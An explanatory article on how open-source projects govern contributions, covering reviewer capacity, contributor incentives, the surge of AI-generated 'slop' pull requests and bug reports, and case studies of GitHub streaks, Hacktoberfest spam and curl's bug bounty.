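# How open-source communities govern contributions when incentives change: reputation systems, contribution standards and automated checks

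## What does an open-source project have to govern?

The owners of open-source software publish its source code, the text that programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone read, copy, change and share it. Well-known examples include the Linux operating system and the Apache web server. Programmers in universities and corporate laboratories were already sharing code in the 1960s, mostly without written terms. Formal rules came in the 1980s. The MIT programmer Richard Stallman founded the Free Software Foundation in the middle of that decade, and it wrote a licence that required anyone who built on the code to keep the result open. According to Lerner and Tirole's *The Simple Economics of Open Source* (2000), projects of that decade also let many developers submit changes but allowed only a small group or a single leader to alter the official version.

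Strangers offer work to open-source projects for their own reasons, and someone inside each project has to decide what to accept. Governance means the rules and habits the project uses to make that decision.

### How a change gets in

GitHub, a website that opened in 2008, has been the dominant host for open-source projects since about 2012, and its procedure is the one most contributors know. A contributor is anyone who submits work to a project. An outside contributor has no right to edit the project's code, so she first makes a fork, a complete copy under her own account that she can change freely. When her change is ready, she opens a pull request (PR), which is a proposal that the project adopt it. The PR has a title, a description and usually a reference to the problem the change solves.

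A maintainer then reads and judges the proposal, which programmers call review. Maintainers have the right to accept changes and the duty to look after the project. GitHub's *Contributing to open source*, a guide for beginners, warns that a maintainer may ask for changes to style or structure, which sometimes means reworking substantial parts of the submission. Review can take several rounds. The maintainer then either merges the PR, which makes the change part of the official version, or closes it, though some PRs never get an answer.

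GitHub's permissions are designed to let more people propose and review changes than merge them. Its *Repository roles for organizations* lists five levels of access to a project, from "read" to "admin". People with "read" access can send a pull request from a fork and post a review of someone else's, but merging requires "write" access or higher.

Producing OSS's *Committers*, a chapter in Karl Fogel's handbook for people who run open-source projects, describes how a contributor typically becomes a "committer", the older word for someone who may change the code directly. Existing committers notice a newcomer whose patches, perhaps all small, apply cleanly, contain no bugs and follow the project's conventions. One of them proposes the newcomer, and if about three agree and nobody objects, the project offers commit access. Fogel ranks good judgement above technical skill, reasoning that someone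 who knows what not to attempt will do little harm. Some projects also grant partial rights, for instance over documentation or translations, where a mistake cannot break the core program.

Maintainers control a kind of certification, but not the code itself, which anyone who dislikes their decisions can fork and develop into a rival version. As Lerner and Tirole point out, when a project's leaders accept a change, users learn that it is of decent quality and fits with the rest of the code. Maintainers need time to check a change before they can honestly certify it.

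### What runs out

Software is what economists call a non-rivalrous good, because a million people can download a program without leaving less of it for the next person. Maintainers' attention is limited, and an hour spent on one pull request is unavailable for any other. Open Path's *The Case for an Institution* makes the same distinction between software, which users cannot overuse, and the people who maintain it, whom they can.

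The writer Nadia Eghbal had made the same point at book length in *Working in Public* (2020). In a passage quoted by Danco (2020) in *Making is Show Business now*, Eghbal blames maintainers' troubles on "excessive participation from users vying for a maintainer's attention" rather than on heavy use of the code. In *An alternate ending to the tragedy of the commons*, Eghbal (now Asparouhova) accepts that using code does not deplete it but thinks that producing it "often has rivalrous properties".

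In March 2026 CNCF, a foundation that supports cloud-computing software, published an account from Kyverno, one of its projects. A maintainer had posted a startled message telling colleagues that 20 pull requests had arrived in 15 minutes. Somebody had to read and understand each one, check that it was correct and safe, and consider whether the project could maintain it for years. Usually reviewers also had questions for the author, and more than one maintainer had to look. Even at half an hour per review, the 20 pull requests would take ten hours.

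A pull request needs more than working code to be accepted. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that maintainers also considered how well a change fit the project's conventions, design and architecture, and that the contributor's reputation and earlier dealings with the project affected the outcome. The same research links growing pull request queues to delayed decisions, which add to the strain on maintainers and keep contributors waiting.

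In *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) call the scarce resource reviewer capacity, which they define as the time and expertise available to assess contributions. They compare it to the common pasture in Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons. Each herder who adds a cow keeps the whole profit but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else, so the herd grows until the grass is gone. Similarly, a contributor who submits an unchecked change saves time by leaving the checking to a reviewer, and other contributors then wait longer for their work to be reviewed. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality.

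A project's reviewing capacity resembles Hardin's shared pasture, with two differences. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, can quit, and a project can expand its reviewing capacity by turning good contributors into maintainers, whereas the pasture has a fixed size. A project that shuts out strangers to protect its reviewers may therefore lose future reviewers. Unlike Hardin's herders, real communities often have rules, as the political economist Elinor Ostrom documented for fisheries, forests and farmland.

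### Why people contribute

Rules on contributions have to deal with whatever brings contributors to the door. Lerner and Tirole, who are economists, found it puzzling that thousands of able programmers would give their work away, and they analysed the choice as a sum:

net benefit = (immediate benefit − immediate cost) + delayed reward

The immediate benefit of contributing can be a salary or a repaired program, as many people first contribute to fix a fault that was getting in the way of their own work. Contributing also takes time, which is less of a burden for someone who enjoys the task. The delayed reward combines career concern (future job offers, shares in a company or access to venture capital) with ego gratification (the wish for recognition from peers). Both depend on displaying talent to an audience, so Lerner and Tirole group them as the signalling incentive. In theory, this incentive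 is stronger when the right audience can see the work, when effort makes a large difference to the result, and when the result is good evidence of talent. Open source has an advantage here over commercial software because outsiders can read exactly what each person wrote and judge how hard the problem was.

Their own evidence came from case studies of projects such as Apache, which credits everyone who helps, including people who only report a problem. Companies such as IBM had hired numerous Apache contributors. Spiegel reports a later, sharper test by Hann and colleagues, who used data on three Apache projects from 1998 to 2002. People who made more contributions did not earn higher wages for it, but those who had risen in Apache's merit-based ranking earned 13% to 27% more, depending on rank, after the researchers controlled for work and programming experience. Employers seem to have paid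 for the judgment of other Apache developers rather than for the number of contributions.

More contributors say they are motivated by learning and fun than by careers or pay. *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 242 contributors in mid-2020. About 93% agreed that they contribute to improve their skills, about 91% for fun, 67% for career prospects and 28% for pay. Lerner and Tirole had been sceptical of fun as an explanation, since a programmer can enjoy working in a commercial team too. The survey does not quite settle the matter, because the answers depend so much on how the question is asked. When the same respondents explained in their own words why they had started, only 4% mentioned their careers. The most common answer, at 29%, was that they needed the software.

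Younger and newer contributors are also more likely to be motivated by their careers. In the survey by Gerosa and colleagues, 12 of the 63 respondents with three years' experience or less gave career as a reason to keep contributing, against 1 of the 65 with fifteen years or more. *What Motivates Whom?* (Nirmani, Khalajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern by age. Among people who had already contributed to open source, 70% of those aged 18 to 24 rated career advancement as a strong motive, compared with 34% of those aged 35 and over. Learning was the leading motive among people who had not yet contributed, and money ranked low for most groups. Neither sample is large or random (Nirmani and colleagues recruited most of their 208 respondents through a site that pays people to take surveys), so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The surveys' agreement on the overall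 pattern is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the people whom maintainers know least, and whose work needs the most checking, are often the ones who gain most from a visible record of contributions.

Averages like these can mislead anyone designing rules. Although most people contribute for pleasure, a prize or a line on a CV can still attract enough extra contributors to lengthen the queue of PRs awaiting review. These rewards don't bring in more reviewers, either. Baltes and colleagues observe that schemes which reward the number of PRs credit only the people who write them.

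### When incentives change

We can also use Lerner and Tirole's sum to define a change in incentives as a change in what contributors gain from a contribution or give up to make it.

Bug bounties are an example of a change in earnings. When a project that used to thank people for reporting security flaws starts to pay for each valid report, more people find it worthwhile to look for flaws, or for things that resemble them. A reward motivates people only if they expect it. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, and some other programmers received shares in Linux companies that went public, but Lerner and Tirole doubt that this had motivated anyone, because nobody had expected it. They add that programmers would start to work with such gifts in mind if the gifts became customary.

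Before pull requests (PRs), a contributor to a typical project sent a patch, a file listing the changed lines, to a mailing list. According to *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, a February 2026 GitHub post by Ashley Wolf, who directs the company's open-source programmes, contributors had to subscribe to the list, read it for a while, learn the local culture, format the patch correctly and explain why it mattered. PRs removed much of this work, as did the "good first issue" label, which maintainers use to mark tasks suitable for beginners. Generative AI has now reduced the work of writing the change as well, but reviewing it takes roughly as much work as before.

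### Effort as a filter

Wolf's title refers to an earlier episode on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that began in 1979 as a link between programmers who used the Unix operating system. By the early 1990s its users were mostly computer professionals, hobbyists and people at universities. Every September a new class of students in North America got access, posted in the wrong places and annoyed the regulars. Within a few weeks they either learned the customs or lost interest. In 1993 commercial internet providers began to sell access to the general public, and AOL, one of the biggest, connected its customers in March 1994. After that, newcomers arrived every day of the year. In January 1994 a Usenet regular, David Fischer, wrote that September 1993 would go down in history as "the September that never ended", and the period became known as Eternal September.

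Usenet's new users were probably no ruder than the students had been, but there were more of them for each person who could show them how things were done, and the quiet months when they could be taught had disappeared. Usenet's customs had depended on an unplanned limit on arrivals.

Open source had a similar limit, because getting a patch onto a mailing list took work. That work did not guarantee a good patch, as Wolf concedes, but it meant that most submissions came from people who had engaged with the project. Low-value submissions still got through. The browser maker Mozilla and the desktop project GNOME had to set up formal systems for sorting bug reports, most of which needed filtering before a developer could usefully spend time on them. Automated scanning tools were also producing waves of low-value reports long before generative AI.

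The effort required to contribute also kept out capable people, because it favoured spare time and persistence over ability. A skilled engineer who had only two free hours a week, or who found a mailing list's customs baffling, might never have sent a patch. Many projects worked hard to lower the barrier for this reason, and Wolf calls the result a good thing. GitHub has a commercial interest in that view (its guide for beginners recommends Copilot, its own AI assistant, at several steps), but it is hard to argue that the older arrangement was fair. Its great practical advantage was that it required no work from maintainers, whereas a project that wants a filter today has to build one and find someone to run it.

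### Three kinds of tool, and three tests

Open-source projects and other online communities have mostly filtered contributions through reputation systems, contribution standards and automated checks. Reputation systems record how people have behaved, and that record determines what they may do or how much attention their work gets. Contribution standards are written rules on what a submission must contain, how its author must make it and who is responsible for it afterwards. Automated checks are programs that test a submission before a person looks at it or before a maintainer merges it. The most common form is continuous integration, in which a server builds and tests every proposed change.

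A community has adapted to a change in incentives if the work it accepts stays good, reviewers can still manage their workload, and capable newcomers can still join. A project has to meet all three conditions at once, because it is easy to meet any one while failing the others. If maintainers refuse all outside work, they preserve quality and reduce their workload, but nobody new joins. If they merge whatever arrives after a glance, newcomers get in easily but the code gets worse. If they study every submission carefully, they may maintain both quality and openness until they burn out.

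Baltes and colleagues urge projects to measure review effort, rework and defects found after merging, both before and after a rule change. These measures cover quality and workload fairly well. Openness to newcomers is harder to measure because a capable person who reads the new rules and goes elsewhere never submits a PR, so the project has no rejection to count.

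## What do AI-generated contributions change?

AI coding tools have made it far easier to write a pull request that looks acceptable, but only somewhat easier to judge one. Someone who knows little about a project can ask an AI agent, a program that works through a task on its own, to pick a known bug, fix it, describe the fix fluently and submit it, and a maintainer still has to review the result. In *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, Wiles (2026) thinks that most of the people now overwhelming maintainers are trying to help.

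Maintainers use the term "AI slop" for AI-generated submissions that take more effort to review than they are worth. Slop can hurt a project even when good contributions are also increasing.

### A worked example

Suppose a maintainer can review 20 PRs a week. At first 20 arrive and 16 are useful, so she reads them all and merges 16. After AI tools spread, 60 arrive and 18 are useful. She can still review only 20, and if she picks them at random, she can expect to find

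20 × 18/60 = 6 useful PRs.

The project receives more good work than before, but it accepts little more than a third as much good work as it used to. Each week another 40 pull requests go unread, of which 12 are useful and 28 are useless.

The result depends on the assumptions, and the table below changes them one at a time.

| Situation | PRs arriving | Useful | Reviewed | Useful PRs merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
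| Before AI tools | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| After AI tools | 60 | 18 | 20 | 6 |
| After, if a useless PR takes a quarter of the usual time | 60 | 18 | 42 | about 13 |
| After, if AI shortens every review by 40% | 60 | 18 | 33 | 10 |
| After, if submissions are as good as they used to be | 60 | 48 | 20 | 16 |

Rejecting slop quickly recovers many of the useful merges it would otherwise displace, so slop that looks like good work does more damage than obvious nonsense. Real maintainers can also review submissions from people they recognise first instead of picking at random, which brings the number of useful merges back up but leaves capable newcomers until last.

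The 40% in the table is close to what developers report. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many open-source projects, published a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers in October 2026. Respondents who used AI estimated that it roughly halved the time they spent writing code and cut their review time by more than 40% (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

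Those averages make the gap between writing and reviewing look smaller than it is for contributors who don't check their AI-generated code. Six in ten contributors in the survey said that they read such code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. That checking takes time, and a contributor who skips it can produce a PR with almost no effort, so AI has reduced the effort of contributing most for the least careful people.

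### How many more pull requests?

Developers merged about 25 million pull requests across GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. These figures cover the whole site and don't separate strangers' contributions to open-source projects from everything else. They also exclude pull requests that maintainers rejected or never answered.

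Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied open-source projects directly in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*. (A DDoS, or distributed denial-of-service attack, floods a website with so many requests that it cannot serve its real visitors.) They took 294 repositories, which hold a project's code and its history, from a directory of projects with tasks for beginners. Each had at least 5,000 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks) and at least 100 contributions a year. After removing accounts marked as bots, they had about 1.2 million PRs and 820,000 issues (reports of faults or requests for features) from January 2023 to December 2025.

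AI tools reached everyone at about the same time, so Afroz and colleagues had no unaffected group of projects for comparison. Instead, they fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, used it to forecast 2025, and treated the difference between the forecast and the actual figures as the effect of AI.

| Contributors | Number of PRs, against forecast | Merge rate, against forecast |
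|---|---|---|
| All | +6.80% | −1.06% |
| Recurring | +6.91% | −3.45% |
| One-time | +5.84% | −18.18% |

The merge rate for one-time contributors, people who submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a project, was about nine percentage points below the forecast based on earlier trends. This implies that maintainers accepted roughly two in five of their pull requests instead of the expected one in two.

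Recurring contributors sent about 497 of the roughly 520 extra PRs a week across the 294 repositories. One-time contributors sent only about 25, though they fared by far the worst that year. A few big projects may also account for much of the increase. Kibana, a data-visualisation program from the company Elastic, went from an average of 364 PRs a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, a rise equal to about a third of the total excess.

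The merge rates are also inconsistent. The overall decline should lie between those of the two groups, but at 1.06% it is smaller than either. This is probably because Afroz and colleagues forecast each series separately, so the forecasts need not be consistent with each other. The direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

Afroz and colleagues could not see who used AI. They chose the start of 2025 as the dividing line because maintainers' complaints clustered in that year, but the tools had spread gradually and some contributors were already using them in the baseline years. The study also had no control group, so it could not separate the effects of AI from those of other changes in 2025, such as GitHub's own growth.

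To check their method, Afroz and colleagues reran it as if the change had come in January 2024, when nothing special happened and a sound method should find no effect. It found none for PRs, but it found significant effects for issues, so the number and handling of issues were already shifting before the supposed cause. They had also predicted more issues, but the number was 8.12% below the forecast.

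Afroz and colleagues point out that issues rebounded sharply towards the end of 2025, and suggest this happened because agents able to search code for bugs arrived later than tools that write code. This explanation may well be right, but they proposed it after seeing the data. For PRs, the study supports the modest conclusion that in 2025 popular projects received somewhat more PRs than earlier trends predicted and accepted a smaller share, especially from people who contributed only once.

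In the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, 59% of maintainers reported a growing number of contributions since generative AI took off, rising to 69% in large projects (those with more than 50 contributors). Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were slop, or 31% in large projects.

The 25% is an average of guesses by 111 people, as Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report*. The organisers recruited respondents through the Linux Foundation's newsletters and social media and through partners such as Red Hat, which paid for the survey. The foundation also offered everyone who finished it a discount on training courses. Maintainers with a grievance may have been keener than others to take part. Published accounts differ on what the respondents were estimating. Zorz describes PRs that are "low quality or AI-generated",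 while Carter, in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, describes PRs that are both. Carter's version is probably more reliable because she leads the foundation's research. The difference matters because careful AI-generated work would count only under Zorz's description.

### What maintainers label as slop

To count slop PRs, Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 of GitHub's most popular and mature repositories for terms such as "slop", "ai spam" or "ai junk" in PR titles and labels. Maintainers sometimes add these terms when they reject a PR as slop. The researchers removed 173 false matches by hand, which left 1,786 PRs from 1,074 authors in 76 repositories.

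The earliest of these PRs dates from July 2024. The monthly count stayed at five or fewer until September 2025, when it reached 13. It was 62 in January 2026, 342 in May, 327 in June and 335 in July, when the data end. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the growth may reflect wider use of the word "slop" rather than an increase in slop.

Nearly all of the PRs flagged as slop (97.9%) were closed without a merge, half of them within about six hours, and projects merged only 11. Maintainers did 90% of the closing, bots about 6% and the contributors about 4%. A maintainer who calls a PR slop has usually already decided to reject it, so these figures don't show the failure rate of AI-generated work. The flagged PRs were ordinary in size. Half consisted of a single commit, which is one recorded set of changes, and the median PR touched two files. Gousios and colleagues found the same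 medians in 166,884 PRs from before AI coding tools existed, of which projects merged about 85%. Two-thirds of the flagged PRs also linked to a relevant issue. Maintainers therefore cannot identify slop by its size and usually have to read at least some of it.

Only 13.9% of the flagged PRs disclosed AI use at the outset, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. The disclosure rate among all contributors who use AI is probably higher, because the sample leaves out people who disclosed it and had their work accepted. In the Linux Foundation's survey, about one contributor in five said they never mention using AI.

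Raskin and colleagues also read the discussions to find out why maintainers had flagged or closed each PR, and sometimes recorded more than one reason. The table shows the most common reasons and a few rarer ones.

| Maintainer's reason | Number of PRs |
|---|---|
| No reason given | 439 |
| Broke the project's rules on AI | 141 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated, with no other reason | 117 |
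| Pointless change | 92 |
| Author's profile, such as a new account opening many PRs | 82 |
| Duplicate of another open PR | 76 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 |
| Fix did not solve the problem | 64 |
| Code failed to build | 42 |
| Possibly malicious | 3 |

A program could check some of these reasons, such as a failed build, but many depend on knowing what the project needs. In 117 cases the maintainer's only reason was an impression that an AI had written the PR, and some of those authors may have been inexperienced people writing their own code. Only 4.1% of authors protested, which is mildly reassuring, although a beginner whose PR was labelled "slop" might leave without objecting.

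Two of the 76 repositories supplied about 42% of the cases. *transformers*, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, had 454, and *click*, a tool for building command-line programs, had 291. Half of the repositories had fewer than five. Most of the PRs closed without a stated reason came from the two large repositories. When Raskin and colleagues excluded them, the number of such PRs fell from 439 to 100, while the share of PRs that disclosed AI use barely changed.

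The total of 1,786 is a lower bound on the number of PRs that maintainers consider slop. The search missed deleted PRs and every project that closes such PRs without using one of the chosen words, so we cannot conclude that the other 9,924 repositories were free of slop. Seven more PRs disappeared while the researchers were working. Maintainers may also have mislabelled some PRs, so the count is not strictly a lower bound on bad AI-generated work. The large gap between this count and the survey's estimate of 25% is unsurprising, because the search misses most unlabelled slop and the survey relies on volunteers' impressions.

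Few low-quality AI-generated contributions seem to reach the finished software. The analyst firm RedMonk examined about 24,000 commits to 15 critical infrastructure projects in the first half of 2026 and found only dozens that a machine had indisputably written. RedMonk warns that this method can only undercount, since people can submit AI-generated code under their own names without mentioning the tool. The finding is still evidence that maintainers of important projects are keeping the worst contributions out, though they have to spend time reading them.

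### Better submissions

Models have improved quickly, and some maintainers now welcome the AI-generated contributions they receive. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal programs, estimates that about 80% of its pull requests involve AI. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) describes the change as a series of waves. At first, he looked through other people's copies of his code and found AI-written patches that hid symptoms without fixing the underlying bug. Someone had also set an agent to work on all his open issues at once, and none of its fixes was worth merging.

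Over the past year, AI-generated fixes have gone from plainly wrong to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". Users who used to send de Icaza complaints now send detailed pull requests. Even when the code needs more work, he values it as proof that someone had a real problem and cared enough to look for a solution.

De Icaza has also reduced his own reviewing work. Before he reads a patch line by line, he runs it through AI review tools from two companies, which routinely find design flaws and rare side effects that would take him hours to trace. If a contributor disappears after submitting a fix for a serious bug, De Icaza can clean up the code and merge it himself. Zorz reports that three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey use AI to help vet submissions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic.

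Balter (2026), in *AI made open source fun again*, describes an even better experience with a 15-year-old WordPress plugin. He made only seven commits to it in 2023, but AI agents have since taken over the dull work, and review now takes minutes instead of evenings. He still reads every change and makes the decisions himself. His situation is easier than that of a maintainer reviewing strangers' PRs, because he chooses his agents' tasks and so knows in advance that he wants the result.

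Security reports have also improved at some projects. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, said in 2025 that slop reports were overwhelming the project. By April 2026, he said that they had stopped and that the number of good reports, nearly all made with AI, kept increasing.

These accounts make it hard to argue that AI-generated contributions are bad in general. But they come from individual projects, so they do not contradict the rise in flagged PRs elsewhere. People who send patches to a specialised library like SwiftTerm have probably found a fault while using it. A famous project also attracts people who want its name on their profile. In the online discussions that Afroz and colleagues analysed, maintainers described contributors who "farm" GitHub activity for their CVs in a difficult job market.

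### Why better code is not enough

Improving models should help most with the problem of bad submissions, since a stronger model writes fewer fixes that fail. However, many of the PRs in the study by Raskin and colleagues had faults that even flawless code would not have fixed. They duplicated someone else's change, addressed an issue assigned to another person, or served no purpose that the maintainer could see. An agent might avoid some of these mistakes if its user tells it to read the project's discussions first.

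Good submissions can also overwhelm a project. In the last row of the worked example, 48 of the 60 PRs are useful. The maintainer merges 16 a week, as many as she ever did, and leaves 32 good ones unread. GitHub acknowledges that even good-faith work can pile up faster than one volunteer can answer. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software, told GitHub that enthusiastic users had long sent the project many PRs that needed nearly identical reviews, and that AI had made this worse.

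Better models may lengthen the queue of contributions awaiting review by enabling more people to make useful changes. AI reviewers can work through part of it, but somebody still has to decide what belongs in the project and take responsibility for it afterwards. According to Carter, 64% of maintainers of large projects said that AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. Rudra reports that their most common worry was burnout (63%), followed by the quality of contributions (60%). The survey found that large projects coped worse than smaller ones, even though they can share the work among more people.

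Many people who now send bug reports to popular open-source projects lack the knowledge to help when a maintainer asks about the flaw, according to Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). The maintainer may then have to investigate alone, even if the report is correct. Robinson estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, whereas some now get hundreds at once.

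De Icaza calls an extreme version of this person a "Promptsplainer". When a maintainer points out a flaw, the Promptsplainer pastes the comment into a chatbot and sends back the output without looking at the code. The maintainer could have asked the chatbot directly, so the contributor adds only delay. De Icaza writes that even an occasional encounter can fill a maintainer with rage. He would still judge contributors by whether they understand the problem, have tested the fix and can discuss it, regardless of which tools they used.

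Conversations during review also help newcomers learn. Afroz and colleagues quote mentors who used to enjoy correcting a beginner's first PR because the mistakes showed what the beginner had misunderstood. One mentor complained that AI-written patches now hide those misunderstandings, and another felt that reviewing had become free work for robots. Accepting a good patch from someone who never understood it brings a project no closer to having another maintainer. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 71% of maintainers agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to start contributing, but more said that new contributors need extra mentoring than said they need less. Only 13% thought AI had improved trust in their community, while 53% said it had not.

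## What happened when contributions earned rewards?

Rewards attracted poor contributions to open-source projects years before people could generate pull requests with chatbots. The rewards ranged from a number on a profile page to thousands of dollars, and most of those who offered them later withdrew them or changed the conditions.

### GitHub's streak counters

Every GitHub profile used to display the user's current and longest "streak", the number of days in a row with a contribution. GitHub removed both counters without warning on 19 May 2016. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, treated the removal as a natural experiment, a change that researchers didn't arrange but can use to compare behaviour before and after. They studied 433,138 developers who had made at least 100 commits and whose location was known, since the developer's time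 zone determines which day a contribution counts towards. They used more than 290 million contributions to work out what each developer's counters would have displayed on any given day.

Many developers gave up their streaks soon after the counters disappeared, though people with streaks of more than 200 days carried on at first. Among streaks that lasted at least two weeks, 4.4% of those that began in the first ten weeks of 2016 went past 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those that began in the same weeks of 2017. The share of days on which developers on long streaks made exactly one contribution fell from 36% before the removal to 32% in the year after it. Some of them had apparently been logging in just to keep their streaks going.

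The evidence on weekend work is weaker. The weekend share of all contributions fell only from 21.88% to 21.79% over the year. A statistical test of the weeks around the removal produced a much larger estimate of the drop, but it shrank from about ten percentage points to about two as Moldon and colleagues included more weeks. They also got results similar to their main estimate when they ran the test as if the change had come in September or October.

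The study had no comparison group of developers who kept their counters, so other changes between 2016 and 2017 may explain part of the decline in long streaks. Moldon and colleagues consider it unlikely that contributions made to save a streak were useful. This is plausible but untested, since they didn't measure code quality. Among about 1,600 developers who had signed up for challenges to code for 100 days in a row, many quit when the counter disappeared, but others kept going without it and stopped almost exactly at day 100.

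The counters had no cash value, but they changed how some people worked. GitHub could remove them overnight because it owned the page they appeared on. It kept the contribution graph, a grid of coloured squares showing a user's activity on each day of the past year, so developers could still show off a busy record.

### A T-shirt for four pull requests

DigitalOcean, a cloud-hosting company, started an annual event called Hacktoberfest in 2013 to encourage people to try open source. The first had 676 participants. By 2020, anyone who made four valid pull requests in October could claim a T-shirt or have a tree planted. In *announcing hacktoberfest 2020* (2020), DigitalOcean said it planned to ship 70,000 shirts.

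In 2020 a YouTube video showed thousands of viewers how to make trivial pull requests. *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*, a case study based on an interview with Phoebe Quincy, who led the event, reports that participants added useless comments to lines of code or "corrected" punctuation that was already right. A maintainer had to read each change, close it, label it as spam, often lock the discussion and then report the sender. On 1 October DeVault (2020), in *Spamtoberfest*, posted a screenshot of a friend's GitHub notifications, 9 of 11 of which were spam.

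DigitalOcean paid for the shirts, but maintainers who had never agreed to take part reviewed the pull requests. The original rules made this worse because participants could send a pull request to any public project, and it counted unless a maintainer marked it as spam or invalid.

DigitalOcean reversed that default on 3 October, two days after the spam began. From then on, PRs counted only if a maintainer had labelled them as accepted for Hacktoberfest, or if the project had opted in and a maintainer had merged or approved them. Maintainers who didn't want to take part could now ignore the event, and new PRs to their projects wouldn't count towards a shirt. PRs submitted before the change still counted under the old rules, so the first spammers could keep the credit they had earned.

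In 2021 the organisers invited six people from the open-source community to advise them. They also began to ban participants who sent several spam pull requests, and gave the T-shirt less prominence in their publicity. Fewer people took part in 2021 than the 169,886 who did in 2020, and they submitted 294,451 accepted pull requests. In 2022, 146,891 people made about 335,000 contributions.

Maintainers reported better contributions in 2021, according to the case study, but it comes from the organisers' side and doesn't count spam before and after. The figures do show that the event kept most of its participants under a much stricter rule, which is some reassurance about newcomers. The rule left one loophole, because anyone who owns a project is its maintainer. Some people had set up fake projects and approved pull requests that their friends opened there. This kind of cheating cost DigitalOcean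 a shirt each time but took no time from maintainers of real projects.

### curl's bug bounty

Billions of phones, cars, televisions and servers use curl to transfer data, so a security flaw in it can affect a large part of the internet. In April 2019 the project began offering money for reports of such flaws through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund backed by software companies, later covered the cost. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* gives the typical reward as roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one.

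The programme worked well for years. At the time of those statistics, curl had received 477 reports, about six a month, and had confirmed 73 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities. Stenberg says that by the end it had confirmed 87 and paid more than $100,000. RedMonk gives a lower total of $86,000, which is probably out of date, since it is close to the $84,260 in Stenberg's earlier statistics.

In 2025 the share of reports that curl confirmed fell below 5%. Each report took up three or four members of the security team for perhaps half an hour each, and sometimes for several hours. Even at the low end of that estimate, the team spent an hour and a half per report, so the work behind each confirmed vulnerability rose from about 10 hours to at least 30:

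- at 15%, about 6.7 reports × 1.5 hours = 10 hours
- at 5%, 20 reports × 1.5 hours = 30 hours

Stenberg tried several milder measures before he ended the bounty, according to LWN, a news site that covers Linux and open source. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. After three or four people answered honestly, everyone stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, and none described an actual vulnerability. The bounty ended on the last day of that month.

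The effect of ending curl's bounty is hard to interpret. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 12 February 2026 noted that fewer reports were arriving but that some were still slop. He warned that it was too early to judge, partly because curl had moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying rewards, because GitHub's reporting tools lacked features that the team needed. As of his 13 March email, no reporter had asked about the missing reward.

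Then the reports improved and multiplied, as Stenberg described on 22 April in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

| Period | Money offered | Number of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | About 6 a month on average | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| March–April 2026 | No | About double 2025 | 15–16% |

With twice as many reports and three times the confirmation rate, curl was confirming vulnerabilities at roughly six times the pace of 2025. Reports that were not vulnerabilities also became about 80% more frequent, although more of them now described another real bug.

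The end of the bounty does not explain the better reports, despite the timing. Stenberg asked other maintainers on social media whether they had seen the same trend, and people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, confirmed it. Curl's decision could not have improved the reports that those projects received. When a reader asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg replied that it had changed nothing and that the tools had changed.

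Money was probably not the whole cause of the earlier flood, either. Stenberg suspected it was a big part of the explanation, but figures he obtained from HackerOne showed that reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or declined slightly over the same year. Something else about curl, perhaps its fame, must have helped attract the slop.

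The firmest conclusion is that curl ended its bounty without losing its good reporters, which was the main risk.

The maintainers' workload, however, got worse. By mid-2026 they were receiving more than one report a day, most of them detailed and many of them right, and Stenberg's wife had started to worry about his hours. In July the project refused all vulnerability reports except those from customers with support contracts. Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers could rest and return to neglected features and pull requests. The influx continued after the break. The release of 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious, and later that month the curl maintainers began handling minor flaws in public, hoping outsiders would share the work.

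### Google asks for better proof, then pauses

In the same year, HackerOne stopped taking submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty while it considered other ways to improve open-source security, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). The fund had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% to repairing them. It sponsored curl's bounty, so curl would have lost its sponsor within about two months even if it had kept the bounty.

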